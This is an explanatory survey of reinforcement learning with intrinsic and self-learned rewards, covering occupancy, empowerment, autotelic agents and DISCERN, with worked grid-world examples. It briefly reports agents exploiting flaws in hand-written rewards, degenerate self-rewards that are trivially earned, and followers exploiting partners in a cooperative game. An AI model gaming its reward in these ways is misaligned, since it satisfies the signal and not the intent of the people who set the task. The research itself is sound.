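# Reward functions an agent learns over states it can reach on its own, and their link to skill discovery

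## Rewards from outside and rewards an agent gives itself

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. A person normally writes the rule that produces this signal. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot, whose designers add up a bonus for surviving, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for effort. Such rules take expertise to write, an agent will exploit flaws in a careless one, and the behaviour it learns from one rule seldom helps with the next. These problems have motivated a proposal, made in several forms over the years, to let the agent find out what it can bring about by its own actions, learn reward functions for those outcomes, and practise achieving them before anyone gives it a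 task.

### A room with a reward, and the same room without one

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid, where each square is a state. At each step the agent picks one of four actions (up, down, left or right), and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this grid, each action in a given state has only one possible result. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

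Now suppose the designer pays 1 for stepping onto the top-right square, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. That is the reward function, R, and with it the room is a complete Markov decision process, the standard formal setting of the field. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a policy that takes the shortest route earns its 1 on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A policy that wastes two moves on the way gets 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

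Even in this tiny room, the agent learns nothing until it happens to reach the right corner, and in a larger world it may never get there. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) gives the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points come only after a long sequence of correct moves and a standard deep-learning agent scores close to zero.

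Delete R and four things remain: the states, the actions, the transition function and the distribution of starting states. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this a reward-free Markov decision process. Nothing in it makes one policy better than another. Policies still differ, though, in where they take the agent, and the usual way to describe that difference is the discounted occupancy, which Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, write (for a finite set of states) as

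d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

Equivalently, d(s) is the probability of finding the agent in state s if we stop it after a random number of steps, nine on average when γ = 0.9. A policy that walks straight to the top-right corner and then keeps pushing against the wall has 0.656 of its occupancy in that corner, a total of 0.344 on the four squares along the way, and none on the remaining four.

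### Many policies in one

A single policy has a single occupancy, which prepares an agent poorly for tasks that are not yet specified. Researchers therefore use a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses its action from the current state and a code z. Different codes produce different behaviour, and a skill is the policy with z fixed at one value.

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a code paired with a goal-achievement function, which scores how well the current state matches the goal. In the room, the code could be the coordinates of a target square, and the function could return 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. This gives nine goals, nine reward functions and one policy. The code doesn't have to be a location. Lintunen (2025) points out in *VendiRL* that any behaviour that maximises some reward function can count as a goal, so the code z could be an arbitrary label from 1 to 4 that gains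 meaning only during training.

Do four labels then give four different behaviours, or one behaviour under four names? Information theory offers a measure. The entropy of a random quantity X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

is the uncertainty about X in bits. An occupancy spread evenly over the nine squares has an entropy of 3.17 bits, the maximum for this room, and the corner-hugging policy above reaches 1.61. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another: I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

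If an agent draws one of four skills Z with equal probability, an observer who hasn't seen its final square S has H(Z) = 2 bits of uncertainty about the skill. If each skill ends in its own corner, S identifies the skill, so H(Z | S) = 0 and the mutual information between Z and S is the full 2 bits. If two skills share a corner and the other two keep their own, the agent ends in the shared corner half of the time. The observer then has 1 bit of uncertainty about which of the two skills the agent used, so H(Z | S) = ½ × 1 = 0.5 and the mutual information drops to 1.5 bits. If all four skills end in the same corner, the mutual information is zero.

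Mutual information doesn't depend on how far apart outcomes lie. Four skills that end in the four squares of the bottom-left block also score 2 bits, even though the agent never crosses the room, because an observer can still tell the four outcomes apart.

### Rewards for knowledge and rewards for competence

Without a task, an agent needs another signal to rank its behaviour. Researchers call this signal an intrinsic reward, a term borrowed from psychology. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), Oudeyer and Kaplan warned against reading "intrinsic" as "internal". A child who does homework in the hope of a dream job has an internal motive, but the homework is a means to something else, so the motive is extrinsic. Machine-learning papers tend to use "intrinsic" more loosely, for any reward that the agent computes for itself rather than receives from the task.

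Oudeyer and Kaplan also drew a line that later surveys have kept, between rewards for knowledge and rewards for competence.

Knowledge rewards encourage an agent to seek novelty or surprise. The simplest gives 1/N(s) for entering a state s, where N(s) is the number of visits so far. In the nine-square room, the first visit to a square gives a reward of 1, the second a half and the tenth a tenth, so the agent keeps heading for squares it has visited less. Counting breaks down in richer worlds because camera images almost never repeat exactly. A common substitute is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict the next state and receives a reward equal to the distance between the prediction and the actual next state, which draws it to places where the model predicts badly. The results depend heavily on how the model represents the state. In the scores that Aubret and colleagues collected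 for Montezuma's Revenge, prediction error on raw pixels reached about 160 points, while prediction error on a better learned representation reached 2,276 in a quarter of the steps.

Rewarding prediction error has a well-known flaw. The agent will keep watching a source of random noise, because no model can predict the next frame. Rewarding *improvement* in prediction avoids this problem in principle, but Oudeyer and Kaplan show how easily a naive version goes wrong. When an agent turns from a leaf blowing in the wind to a blank white wall, its prediction error drops sharply, so it is rewarded even though it has learned nothing.

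Competence rewards depend on how well an agent can control what happens. An agent rewarded for reaching goals it has set itself will practise until it reaches them reliably. If the reward depends instead on whether a classifier can identify the skill from the states visited, the agent learns skills that visit different states. Empowerment measures how many distinct futures the agent can bring about from its current state, so rewarding it draws the agent to states that keep its options open. Oudeyer and Kaplan classed empowerment as a knowledge-based reward, but most later authors class it as competence-based. An agent can predict something perfectly without being able to control it, such as the movement of a wall clock's hands.

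The broadest comparison so far favours the knowledge family. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards inside one learning system. It splits the knowledge family into curiosity (rewards built on prediction) and entropy (rewards for spreading out over states), and keeps competence as a third group. Each agent explored under its intrinsic reward and trained a predictive model of its world on what it saw. A separate policy, trained inside that model, then attempted the task. Curiosity performed best overall. On simulated bodies with direct access to joint positions, many methods matched an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools that the agents played from images, the best method reached 51% of the performance of an agent trained on the task, and many of the entropy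 and competence methods did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that estimates of mutual information get worse when the input is an image.

That result should concern anyone who favours competence rewards, but it doesn't quite test their purpose. The experiment scored the experience each reward led the agent to collect, and never reused the skills.

### A reward function the agent holds and revises

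Most of the formulas above stay fixed while the agent's counts and models change. In the central proposal of this literature, the agent instead has its own reward function, typically a neural network, which it adjusts from experience and uses to train its policy. Colas and colleagues give the most complete general recipe for such agents, which they call autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Their loop works as follows, with the nine-square room as the example.

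1. The agent observes its starting state and draws a goal code from its goal sampler. Say it draws the top-right corner.
2. It acts under the policy for that code and stores every transition (state, action, next state) in a memory. Early in training it misses, and ends up in the middle of the right-hand column.
3. It takes a batch of stored transitions and relabels them with other goals. The walk that failed to reach the corner is a perfectly good example of how to reach the square where it ended.
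4. It passes each relabelled transition through its own reward function, R(s, a, s′ | z), to get an internal reward.
5. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy on those rewards.
6. The agent updates its goal codes, then its reward function, then its goal sampler, and starts again.

Relabelling requires the agent to know the reward function. Ordinarily, the agent receives only a number for each transition, so it cannot work out what reward the same transition would have earned under a different goal. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) identifies the need to know the reward function as the method's only constraint.

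Few systems both generate their own goals and learn the rewards for reaching them. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, but in most of the work they survey, an engineer fixes the set of goals in advance and uses distance to the target as the reward. A few methods also learn the reward. Some estimate how many steps separate the current state from the goal and reward the agent for reducing that number. DISCERN learns a measure of similarity between the current state and a goal state. Skill-discovery methods use the skill classifier itself as the reward.

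An agent that learns its reward function, unlike one with a fixed reward, can make the reward trivial to earn. A function that returns 1 on every square for every goal makes any policy perfect and teaches the agent nothing, so the rule for updating the reward has to exclude such functions. One way to do this is to maximize the mutual information I(Z; S) between the goal Z and the states S the agent visits. Under the constant reward, the goal has no effect on where the agent goes, so nothing pushes I(Z; S) above zero. To increase it, the agent has to draw varied goals, which raises H(Z), and visit states that reveal which goal it was pursuing, which lowers H(Z | S). Colas and colleagues use this decomposition to connect goal-setting agents with skill discovery and empowerment.

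A reward that keeps changing is also harder to learn from. Lintunen notes that the same transition, under the same goal, can earn one reward before an update and another after it. Pratticò and colleagues write that an agent trained on novelty, prediction error or skill diversity may discover many states during training but finish with a policy that mostly stays in a small region, because it loses the behaviour that reached earlier states once the reward for them disappears.

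The idea has no single founding paper and no agreed name. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) traces curiosity rewards to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work, puts autotelic agents and goal exploration in a separate strand, and adds systems such as POWERPLAY, POET and XLand, which widen the range of problems or environments an agent meets during training. Other authors use the terms skill discovery, empowerment, reward-free pretraining or neural reward functions. These groups do not always read each other's work. Colas and colleagues complain that recent empowerment papers rarely mention goals or goal-conditioned rewards, even though the classifiers in those papers play the same role as those rewards.

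### Rewards learned from people

Learning a reward function is routine elsewhere in the field, and the best-known versions start from human judgement. Yu and colleagues describe two. In learning from demonstrations, an expert performs the task and the algorithm looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. A standard version assumes that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. In learning from preferences, people compare two stretches of behaviour, and a model learns to score the preferred one higher. Developers have used this method to make language models follow human intentions.

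Both methods learn a reward that can be checked against a standard outside the agent. If a preference model is wrong, a new set of human comparisons will show the error. A reward function that an agent learns for the squares of its room has no such standard. It is accurate if it recognises each square, whether or not anyone will ever want the agent to stand there, so its accuracy is weak evidence of its usefulness, and vice versa.

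The reward an agent gives itself is not entirely its own either. Yu and colleagues list prediction error, visit counts and skill discovery as rewards with a human source, which is fair because a researcher chose the formula and the agent fills in the values. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes building agents that represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals as a major open challenge. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that standards of success arise from the agent's own organisation, and finds that no existing method meets it.

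## Defining the states an agent can reach by its own actions

An agent can only practise outcomes it is able to bring about, so any method that learns rewards for such outcomes depends on a definition of "able". Definitions differ in how many steps they allow, how reliable the agent has to be, whether it must fix its actions in advance or may react along the way, and how they treat chance events and other agents. In one grid world described below, the same measure gives about 5 reachable states if the agent fixes its actions in advance and about 46 if it may react.

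### Luck and control

Researchers often call a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero chance of eventually getting there. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that shows how weak this condition is. The agent's first move sends it at random to one of several intermediate states, all of which lead to a single final state. Each intermediate state counts as reachable, although the agent cannot choose which one it lands in. The agent can get to the final state every time, even though that state is further away.

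They therefore use a stricter condition. A state s is L-controllable from a starting state s₀ if

min over π of E[ number of steps from s₀ to s under π ] ≤ L.

The states that meet this condition form the agent's reachable set. The condition covers both time and reliability, because the average arrival time is infinite for any policy that might never arrive.

Tarbouriech and colleagues also give the agent a reset action that returns it to s₀, so that one bad move can't trap it forever. The reset also lets the agent retry until it reaches a state that it can only reach by chance on any single try. Suppose there are ten intermediate states, all equally likely, and the agent is trying to reach a particular one. This takes ten tries on average, with nine resets in between, for a total of 19 steps. The state is therefore out of reach for L = 3 but within reach for L = 19.

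The agent doesn't know its reachable set in advance. Lim and Auer, whose work this paper builds on, proved that finding it may take a number of steps exponential in L, because the route to a controllable state may run through states the agent cannot control. The paper's algorithm, DisCo, avoids this by counting only states the agent can reach through states it already controls, and by resetting whenever the agent strays.

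1. It starts with a set that contains only s₀.
2. It tries every action in every state of the set until it has a good estimate of where each action leads, and notes any new states it sees.
3. It computes the fastest route to each promising new state, using only states already in the set.
4. If the nearest one is at most L steps away on average, DisCo adds it to the set and starts another round. Otherwise it stops.

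The number of steps this needs grows with L⁵ and with the number of states the agent can control in this way, but only logarithmically with the size of the whole world. However, the restriction excludes some controllable states. In the example with the random first move and L = 3, the restricted set contains only the starting state.

### The occupancies an agent can achieve

The discounted occupancy d(s) is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s. The occupancies an agent can achieve show how long it can stay in each state, which a list of reachable states leaves out. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of three cells can go left, stay or go right, and starts in the middle with γ = 0.9. If it stays in the middle, its occupancy is (0, 1, 0). If it steps left and stays there, its occupancy is (0.9, 0.1, 0), and if it steps right and stays there, it is (0, 0.1, 0.9).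 No policy achieves (1, 0, 0), because the agent always spends its first time step in the middle.

These three occupancies are the corners of a triangle, and each point inside it is the occupancy of some policy. For example, (0.45, 0.55, 0) is halfway between the occupancies for staying and going left. The agent could achieve it by tossing a coin at the start to choose one of those two policies and then keeping to it, or by moving left with probability 1/11 whenever it is in the middle cell.

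Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) describe the general case in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. Any weighted average of achievable occupancies is also achievable, so they form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Every corner is the occupancy of some deterministic policy, but not every deterministic policy has its occupancy at a corner. For example, an agent that deterministically shuttles between the left and middle cells has occupancy (0.47, 0.53, 0), which lies on an edge of the triangle.

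The polytope depends on where the agent starts. If the agent starts in the left cell, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0.09, 0.81), and the triangle has 10% less area. The polytope's corners also matter in the theory of how well skills prepare an agent for later tasks.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a single number for how much an agent can do. They treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing its actions, and receives it through its own sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest number of bits that could get through. For n steps from state s, with sensors that show the whole state,

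Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | S₀ = s).

The maximum is taken over every probability distribution on action sequences, so the result depends on what the agent could do, not on what it normally does. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

When nothing is random, the formula becomes very simple. As Salge, Glackin and Polani show in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor states the agent can reach. A corridor of five cells gives these values in bits, with the number of cells within reach in brackets:

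| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 1.00 (2) | 1.58 (3) | 2.00 (4) | 2.32 (5) |
| Next to the end | 1.58 (3) | 2.00 (4) | 2.32 (5) | 2.32 (5) |
| Middle | 1.58 (3) | 2.32 (5) | 2.32 (5) | 2.32 (5) |

The number of steps determines which differences the measure can detect. With one step, the middle cell scores no higher than its neighbours. With two it scores higher, and with four all the cells score the same. Klyubin and colleagues note that in an open grid empowerment grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, but jumps once an object the agent can manipulate comes within range.

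Adding a lamp to the corridor that is on or off at random at each step, with equal probability, doubles the number of states from five to ten. After one step from the middle cell, the entropy of the state is 1.58 + 1 = 2.58 bits. Someone who knows the action still has 1 bit of uncertainty, about the lamp, so the mutual information is 1.58 bits, the same as before. But an agent that earns 1/N(s) for each visit now has twice as many states to visit. Ten independent lamps would increase the number of states to 5,120 without changing the agent's empowerment.

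Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra tested this with trained agents in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016). Two objects that moved at random through a four-room grid made no difference to the empowerment the agent reached. In a second test, the agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits. Its actions changed which digits appeared, but the environment chose a random image of each. There were billions of possible pictures but only 100 combinations of digits the agent could control, and its estimated empowerment was equivalent to 99.5 states.

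Randomness does cost the agent empowerment when it interferes with the agent's own actions. Suppose that in the five-cell corridor each attempt to move fails 20% of the time and leaves the agent where it was. If the agent is still in the middle cell after one step, an observer can't tell whether it chose to stay or slipped. Write u for the probability that the agent actually moves and h(u) for the entropy of a coin with that bias. The mutual information comes to

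h(u) + u − (u / 0.8) h(0.2) ≈ h(u) + 0.098u,

which peaks at 1.05 bits when u is about 0.52. The middle cell has therefore dropped from 1.58 bits to 1.05, the equivalent of about two perfectly reliable outcomes instead of three. An end cell drops from 1 bit to 0.62. In larger problems the same maximisation needs an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

The effect is more abrupt under the stricter condition of Tarbouriech and colleagues. Moving to the next cell now takes 1.25 steps on average, so with L = 1 the middle cell's neighbours are no longer in the reachable set.

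Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. If the agent in the slip-free corridor has a sensor that reports only whether it is in an end cell, it can't change the reading in one step from the middle, so its empowerment there is zero. At the end it can stay or step away, which gives it 1 bit and reverses the earlier ranking of the two cells. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" matrix to specify which components of the state count. This choice can be a practical necessity. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted only the agent's inventory in Crafter, a survival game. If it had also counted health, the agent could have gained empowerment from a skill that harms it.

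### Fixed plans and reacting policies

Klyubin and colleagues' formula is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions and carries it out without observing where it is. In the slippery corridor, suppose the agent's goal is to be exactly one cell to the right after two steps. Its best fixed plan is to go right and then stay, which works 80% of the time. An agent that observes its position can try again after a slip and stay after a success, which works 96% of the time.

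Salge and colleagues expected such feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but Gregor and colleagues found that it made a large difference in grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. They trained agents in these grids and converted the estimated empowerment into an approximate number of reachable states.

| Grid | Steps | Fixed sequence | Reacting policy |
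|---|---|---|---|
| Open, size 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These figures come from trained agents, so part of the gap could reflect how well each one learned. Another experiment avoids that problem because they computed its open-loop values exactly. In a square laid out like a chessboard, only left and right are safe on one colour, and only up and down on the other. A wrong move throws the agent into a corner from which it rarely escapes. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that acts without observing the board soon loses track of which colour it is on, while a policy that observes the board crosses the square safely. Open-loop empowerment inside the square is low and falls as the action sequences get longer. It is highest in a narrow corridor connected to the square, so an agent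 that sought it would prefer to stay there.

Feedback complicates the mathematics. Once actions respond to states, the two are correlated in both directions, and ordinary mutual information no longer isolates the agent's influence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Capdepuy with the standard solution, a quantity called directed information. In the version that *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses, it is

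Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, beyond what the earlier states revealed. The maximum over policies that react to observations is at least as high as the maximum over fixed action sequences, because a fixed sequence is a policy whose actions don't depend on observations.

This version also counts the whole path instead of only the last state. In two steps from the middle of the slip-free corridor, the agent has five possible destinations but nine distinguishable paths, so its score rises from 2.32 to 3.17 bits. This is an improvement only if two routes to the same place should count as different achievements.

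### Potential and effective empowerment

The formulas so far rate a state by the best that any agent with the same body and sensors could do there. A particular agent's skills may fall well short of that. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. Standing on the peak with many trails to choose from is one kind of control, and walking down a chosen trail is another.

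They define both in terms of a code Z that selects a reacting policy, and a future state S₊ drawn from the discounted occupancy of that policy. For a set of skills π that starts in s₀,

effective empowerment: E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s₀)

potential empowerment: E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀).

The three-cell corridor shows how effective and potential empowerment differ. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the middle and has two equally likely skills, going left and going right, has an effective empowerment of 0.90 bits. The value is below 1 because an observer who looks at a random moment will find the agent still in the middle one time in ten, and then can't tell which skill it is using. Adding a third skill that stays put, and choosing the best mix of the three, raises effective empowerment to 1.26 bits. This is the potential empowerment of the middle cell, since the three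 skills sit at the corners of the polytope and no other set does better. The left cell's potential empowerment is lower, at 1.13 bits. If all three of the agent's skills went left, its effective empowerment in the middle would be zero, but the middle cell's potential empowerment would still be 1.26 bits.

Any set of skills therefore gives a lower bound on a state's potential empowerment. In a large world, an agent can usually compute only this bound, so a low value may mean either that the state offers few options or that the agent hasn't learned to use them. Gregor and colleagues argue that an option the agent can't learn to use is worth nothing to it. But they also want an agent to head for states where it expects to have the most control after further learning, which requires estimating skills it doesn't yet have. Training an agent to seek out such states is a separate problem from training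 the skills.

### Controlling one thing at a time

Empowerment measures how much an agent can control, but not which things it controls. An agent that can reach every square in a five-by-five room has an empowerment of 4.64 bits. This score does not show that the agent controls two separate things, its column and its row. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) proposes a way for the agent to find them.

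The agent learns K features of what it sees, f₁ to f_K, and pairs each with its own policy, π₁ to π_K. Policy π_k should change feature f_k and leave the others alone. The paper calls this selectivity:

sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ],

where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. Suppose one feature is the agent's column and the other its row. A step to the right changes only the column, so the column feature scores 1. Now suppose the agent has learned the sum and the difference of row and column instead. These two numbers locate the agent just as well, but a step to the right changes both equally, and each scores only ½.

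Selectivity is a reward that the agent learns alongside its behaviour. The policies learn to maximise it, and the features adjust so that the policies can get more of it. In most of the experiments, training also penalised the agent if it couldn't reconstruct the original image from the features, which kept the features informative.

The first experiment used a small square on a 12-by-12-pixel grid, with four actions that moved it up, down, left or right. The agent saw only pixels, but two of its four features came to track the square's vertical position and the other two its horizontal position. A network trained only to reconstruct the image did so equally well but never separated vertical from horizontal position. The method still worked when half of the agent's actions failed or had the wrong effect at random. In a second grid, with two handwritten digits that the agent could move separately,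 the method recovered all four coordinates from selectivity alone, though more slowly than with the reconstruction penalty.

A third experiment replaced the fixed list of features with a continuous range of codes, in a maze where the agent had two identical "up" actions and one diagonal action. The agent learned four directions of change. It represented both "up" actions with the same direction and didn't learn a separate direction for the diagonal action, because "down" and "left" already accounted for it.

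These are toy problems with single-step policies and a fixed set of objects. If the number of objects varies, the agent needs to track which feature belongs to which object, and the paper leaves that unsolved. The formula can also give a high score to a feature the agent has no influence over, such as one that tracks the lamp in the corridor. While the agent stays put, only the lamp changes, so this feature has a selectivity of 1 each time the lamp flips, or ½ on average. The paper also suggests a version that counts only increases in a feature, but this still leaves the lamp with a score of ¼. Mutual information gives the lamp zero because it compares what happens under different actions.

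### States no agent reaches alone

The definitions above treat everything except the agent, including other agents, as part of its environment. *Goal Revelation* explicitly averages over a robot's actions when it computes a person's empowerment, so the result depends on how the robot behaves. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict accurately. A less helpful or less predictable partner can shrink an agent's reachable set even if the agent's own abilities haven't changed.

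*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2023) studied agents with some goals that need two of them. Two agents shared a room with six landmarks on the walls. Six goals required either agent to reach a particular landmark, and fifteen required the pair to reach two different landmarks. Each agent drew its own goal at random, couldn't see the other's, and received a reward only when its own goal was met. In tests, both agents received the same goal.

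Agents that chose their goals independently during training earned an average test reward of 0.83. Pairs that always trained on a shared goal earned 0.92, and pairs that shared a goal in half of the episodes earned 0.91. Nearly all of the independent agents' shortfall came from the cooperative goals.

The most likely cause is a lack of practice. Two agents that each draw from 21 goals at random will pick the same cooperative goal in only 15 of 441 cases, or 3.4%. Many other pairings make success impossible for at least one of them. Nisioti and colleagues considered whether the agents were instead held back because they couldn't tell an impossible episode from their own mistake. When each agent could see both goals, the agents learned to recognise impossible pairings but performed about the same as before. With only three landmarks, where matching goals are more common, independent agents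 eventually caught up.

Training on shared goals also helped agents divide the work. When agents always trained this way, each went to its preferred landmark of a pair 92% of the time, compared with 72% for independent agents. When each agent keeps to its own landmark, neither has to guess where the other is going.

The agents could also learn to coordinate without an outside planner. Before each episode, a randomly chosen leader picked a goal and sent one of 30 initially meaningless messages, and the follower chose its own goal in response. Both kept a table of the reward each combination of goal and message had brought. The messages gradually acquired meanings, and the pair reached 0.91, close to the result with goals assigned from outside. When Nisioti and colleagues raised the relative reward for cooperative goals, some followers learned to exploit their partner. If the leader signaled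 that it was heading for one landmark, these followers chose the higher-reward goal that combined that landmark with another.

The researchers supplied the list of goals and the rule for success, so the agents only had to discover how to achieve the goals. An agent in this setting still has trouble judging which goals it can reach. When each agent tried to focus on the goals where its success rate was changing fastest, its estimates for cooperative goals were too noisy to be useful, because success depended on what its partner was doing.

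## Learning a reward for reaching a chosen state

The two agents in the landmark room did not need to learn a reward, because the researchers' program could read their coordinates and check whether they had arrived. An agent that sees only camera images has no coordinates to check, so if its goal is a picture of an earlier state, it needs a way to score how well the current picture matches. Comparing the two pixel by pixel works badly.

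Suppose the agent steers a submarine that covers 20 pixels of the screen, among fish that cover 200 and that the agent doesn't control. A misplaced submarine makes up to 40 pixels differ from the goal image (20 where it is and 20 where it should be), while misplaced fish make up to 400 differ. The submarine accounts for the same 40 pixels whether it is across the screen from its target or right beside it, so moving closer doesn't increase the reward until the two positions overlap.

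A learned reward should therefore depend on everything the agent can move, however small, but not on the fish. These demands conflict because, in the agent's data, an object it hasn't yet learned to push looks much like one it can't control.

### DISCERN

The system that set the pattern for this work is DISCERN, short for Discriminative Embedding Reward Networks, which Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*. It learns the reward and the goal-conditioned policy together, by maximising the mutual information between the goal G and the state S_T at the end of an episode of T steps:

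I(G ; S_T) = H(G) + E[ log p(G | S_T) ].

Nobody can compute the true probability p(G | S_T) for images, so DISCERN puts a learned guess, q, in its place. This can only lower the total. The gap between the two versions is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is never negative. So

I(G ; S_T) ≥ H(G) + E[ log q(G | S_T) ].

Variational Intrinsic Control used the same bound with abstract codes instead of goal images. The term H(G) depends on neither the policy nor q, so DISCERN drops it. The remaining term trains q to identify the goal from the final state and the policy to end in states that make this easy.

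A distribution over all possible images would still be very hard to learn. DISCERN avoids this by drawing its goals from a buffer of 1,024 images the agent has already seen, and q only has to identify the goal from a short list.

1. The agent draws a goal image at random from the buffer.
2. It acts for a fixed number of steps (50 on Atari games, 100 on simulated bodies).
3. A small network, the embedding, turns the final image and the goal image into 32 numbers each, scaled to a vector of length 1. The dot product of the two vectors is their cosine similarity, ℓ, which lies between −1 and 1.
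4. The agent receives max(0, ℓ) as its reward for the last step, and 0 for all earlier steps.
5. A quarter of the time, DISCERN relabels the episode: it replaces the goal with one of the last three images and sets the reward to 1.
6. The learner draws four other images from the buffer as decoys, and adjusts the embedding so that the final image lies closer to the goal than to the decoys.
7. Each new image has a 1-in-1,000 chance of replacing a random image in the buffer, so the goals change as the agent reaches new places.

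In step 6, q is a softmax over the similarities:

q(goal | final state) = exp(βℓ_goal) / [ exp(βℓ_goal) + Σₖ exp(βℓₖ) ],

where the sum runs over the decoys. The inverse temperature β controls how sharply q favours the closest image, and DISCERN sets it to the number of decoys plus one. Take three decoys, so β = 4, and suppose the final image has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the decoys. The four exponentials are 36.6, 2.2, 1.5 and 1, and q gives the goal a probability of 36.6 / 41.3 = 0.89. If the buffer held only these four images and q always did this well, the bound would be 2 + log₂ 0.89 = 1.83 bits, out of a possible 2.

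The agent's reward is the similarity, 0.9, although the bound suggests using log q, where q is the probability of the goal. If one decoy happens to look almost like the goal, with a similarity of 0.85 instead of 0.2, q falls to 0.53 even though the agent did nothing differently. The similarity reward stays at 0.9. Warde-Farley and colleagues found it less noisy than log q and easier to learn from.

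The decoys also rule out a constant reward. If the embedding mapped every image to the same vector, q would give each of the five candidates a probability of 0.2, no better than guessing, and training would move the embedding away from that solution.

Warde-Farley and colleagues describe the procedure as a cooperative game. An imitator receives the goal image and acts. A teacher looks at the final state and guesses which image the imitator was given, and both succeed if the guess is right. The imitator can't signal with parts of the scene it doesn't control, so the teacher learns to disregard them. But the imitator also gains little from signaling more than the teacher needs to guess correctly.

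### What DISCERN's agents learned to match

On two Atari games, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, a goal counted as reached if the player's character ended within 10% of the playable area of its goal position along each axis. DISCERN's agent reached a large fraction of the goals. Warde-Farley and colleagues also tried three other rewards with the same policy network and the same relabelling: pixel distance, distance in an embedding trained to reconstruct its input, and the output of an adversarial network. Agents trained with these rewards did not reach goals reliably in either game. In Seaquest, DISCERN's agent matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish.

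Relabelling alone did not produce this result. An agent trained only on relabelled goals, with no learned reward, reached 12% of the goals in Seaquest and 11.4% in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same as random actions. An agent trained with the learned reward but without relabelling reached 11.4% and 8%.

Results were more mixed on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that the agent saw only as images. DISCERN beat the other rewards on several bodies but not all, and no method reached a meaningful share of goals when a robot arm had to handle a ball. In cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, DISCERN always matched the position of the cart but not the angle of the pole. With a robotic finger that can spin an object, it matched the finger and ignored the object. In DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D world, the agent reproduced the wall and horizon from the goal image but didn't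 learn to return to the same place and viewpoint.

DISCERN ignored the pole just as it ignored the fish, even though a good enough policy can control the pole. This may have happened because of the game between imitator and teacher. If the cart's position is enough to tell the goal from four decoys, matching the pole as well barely improves the guess. The reward helps the agent find something it can control, but gives it little incentive to control everything it could.

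### Distances learned from movement

Robots that handle objects face the same problem, because the arm is easy to move and fills much of the camera image. In *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019) learned a reward from a robot's random movements before training any policy. Like relabelling, their method treats any sequence of actions, even a random one, as a good example of how to reach the state where it ends.

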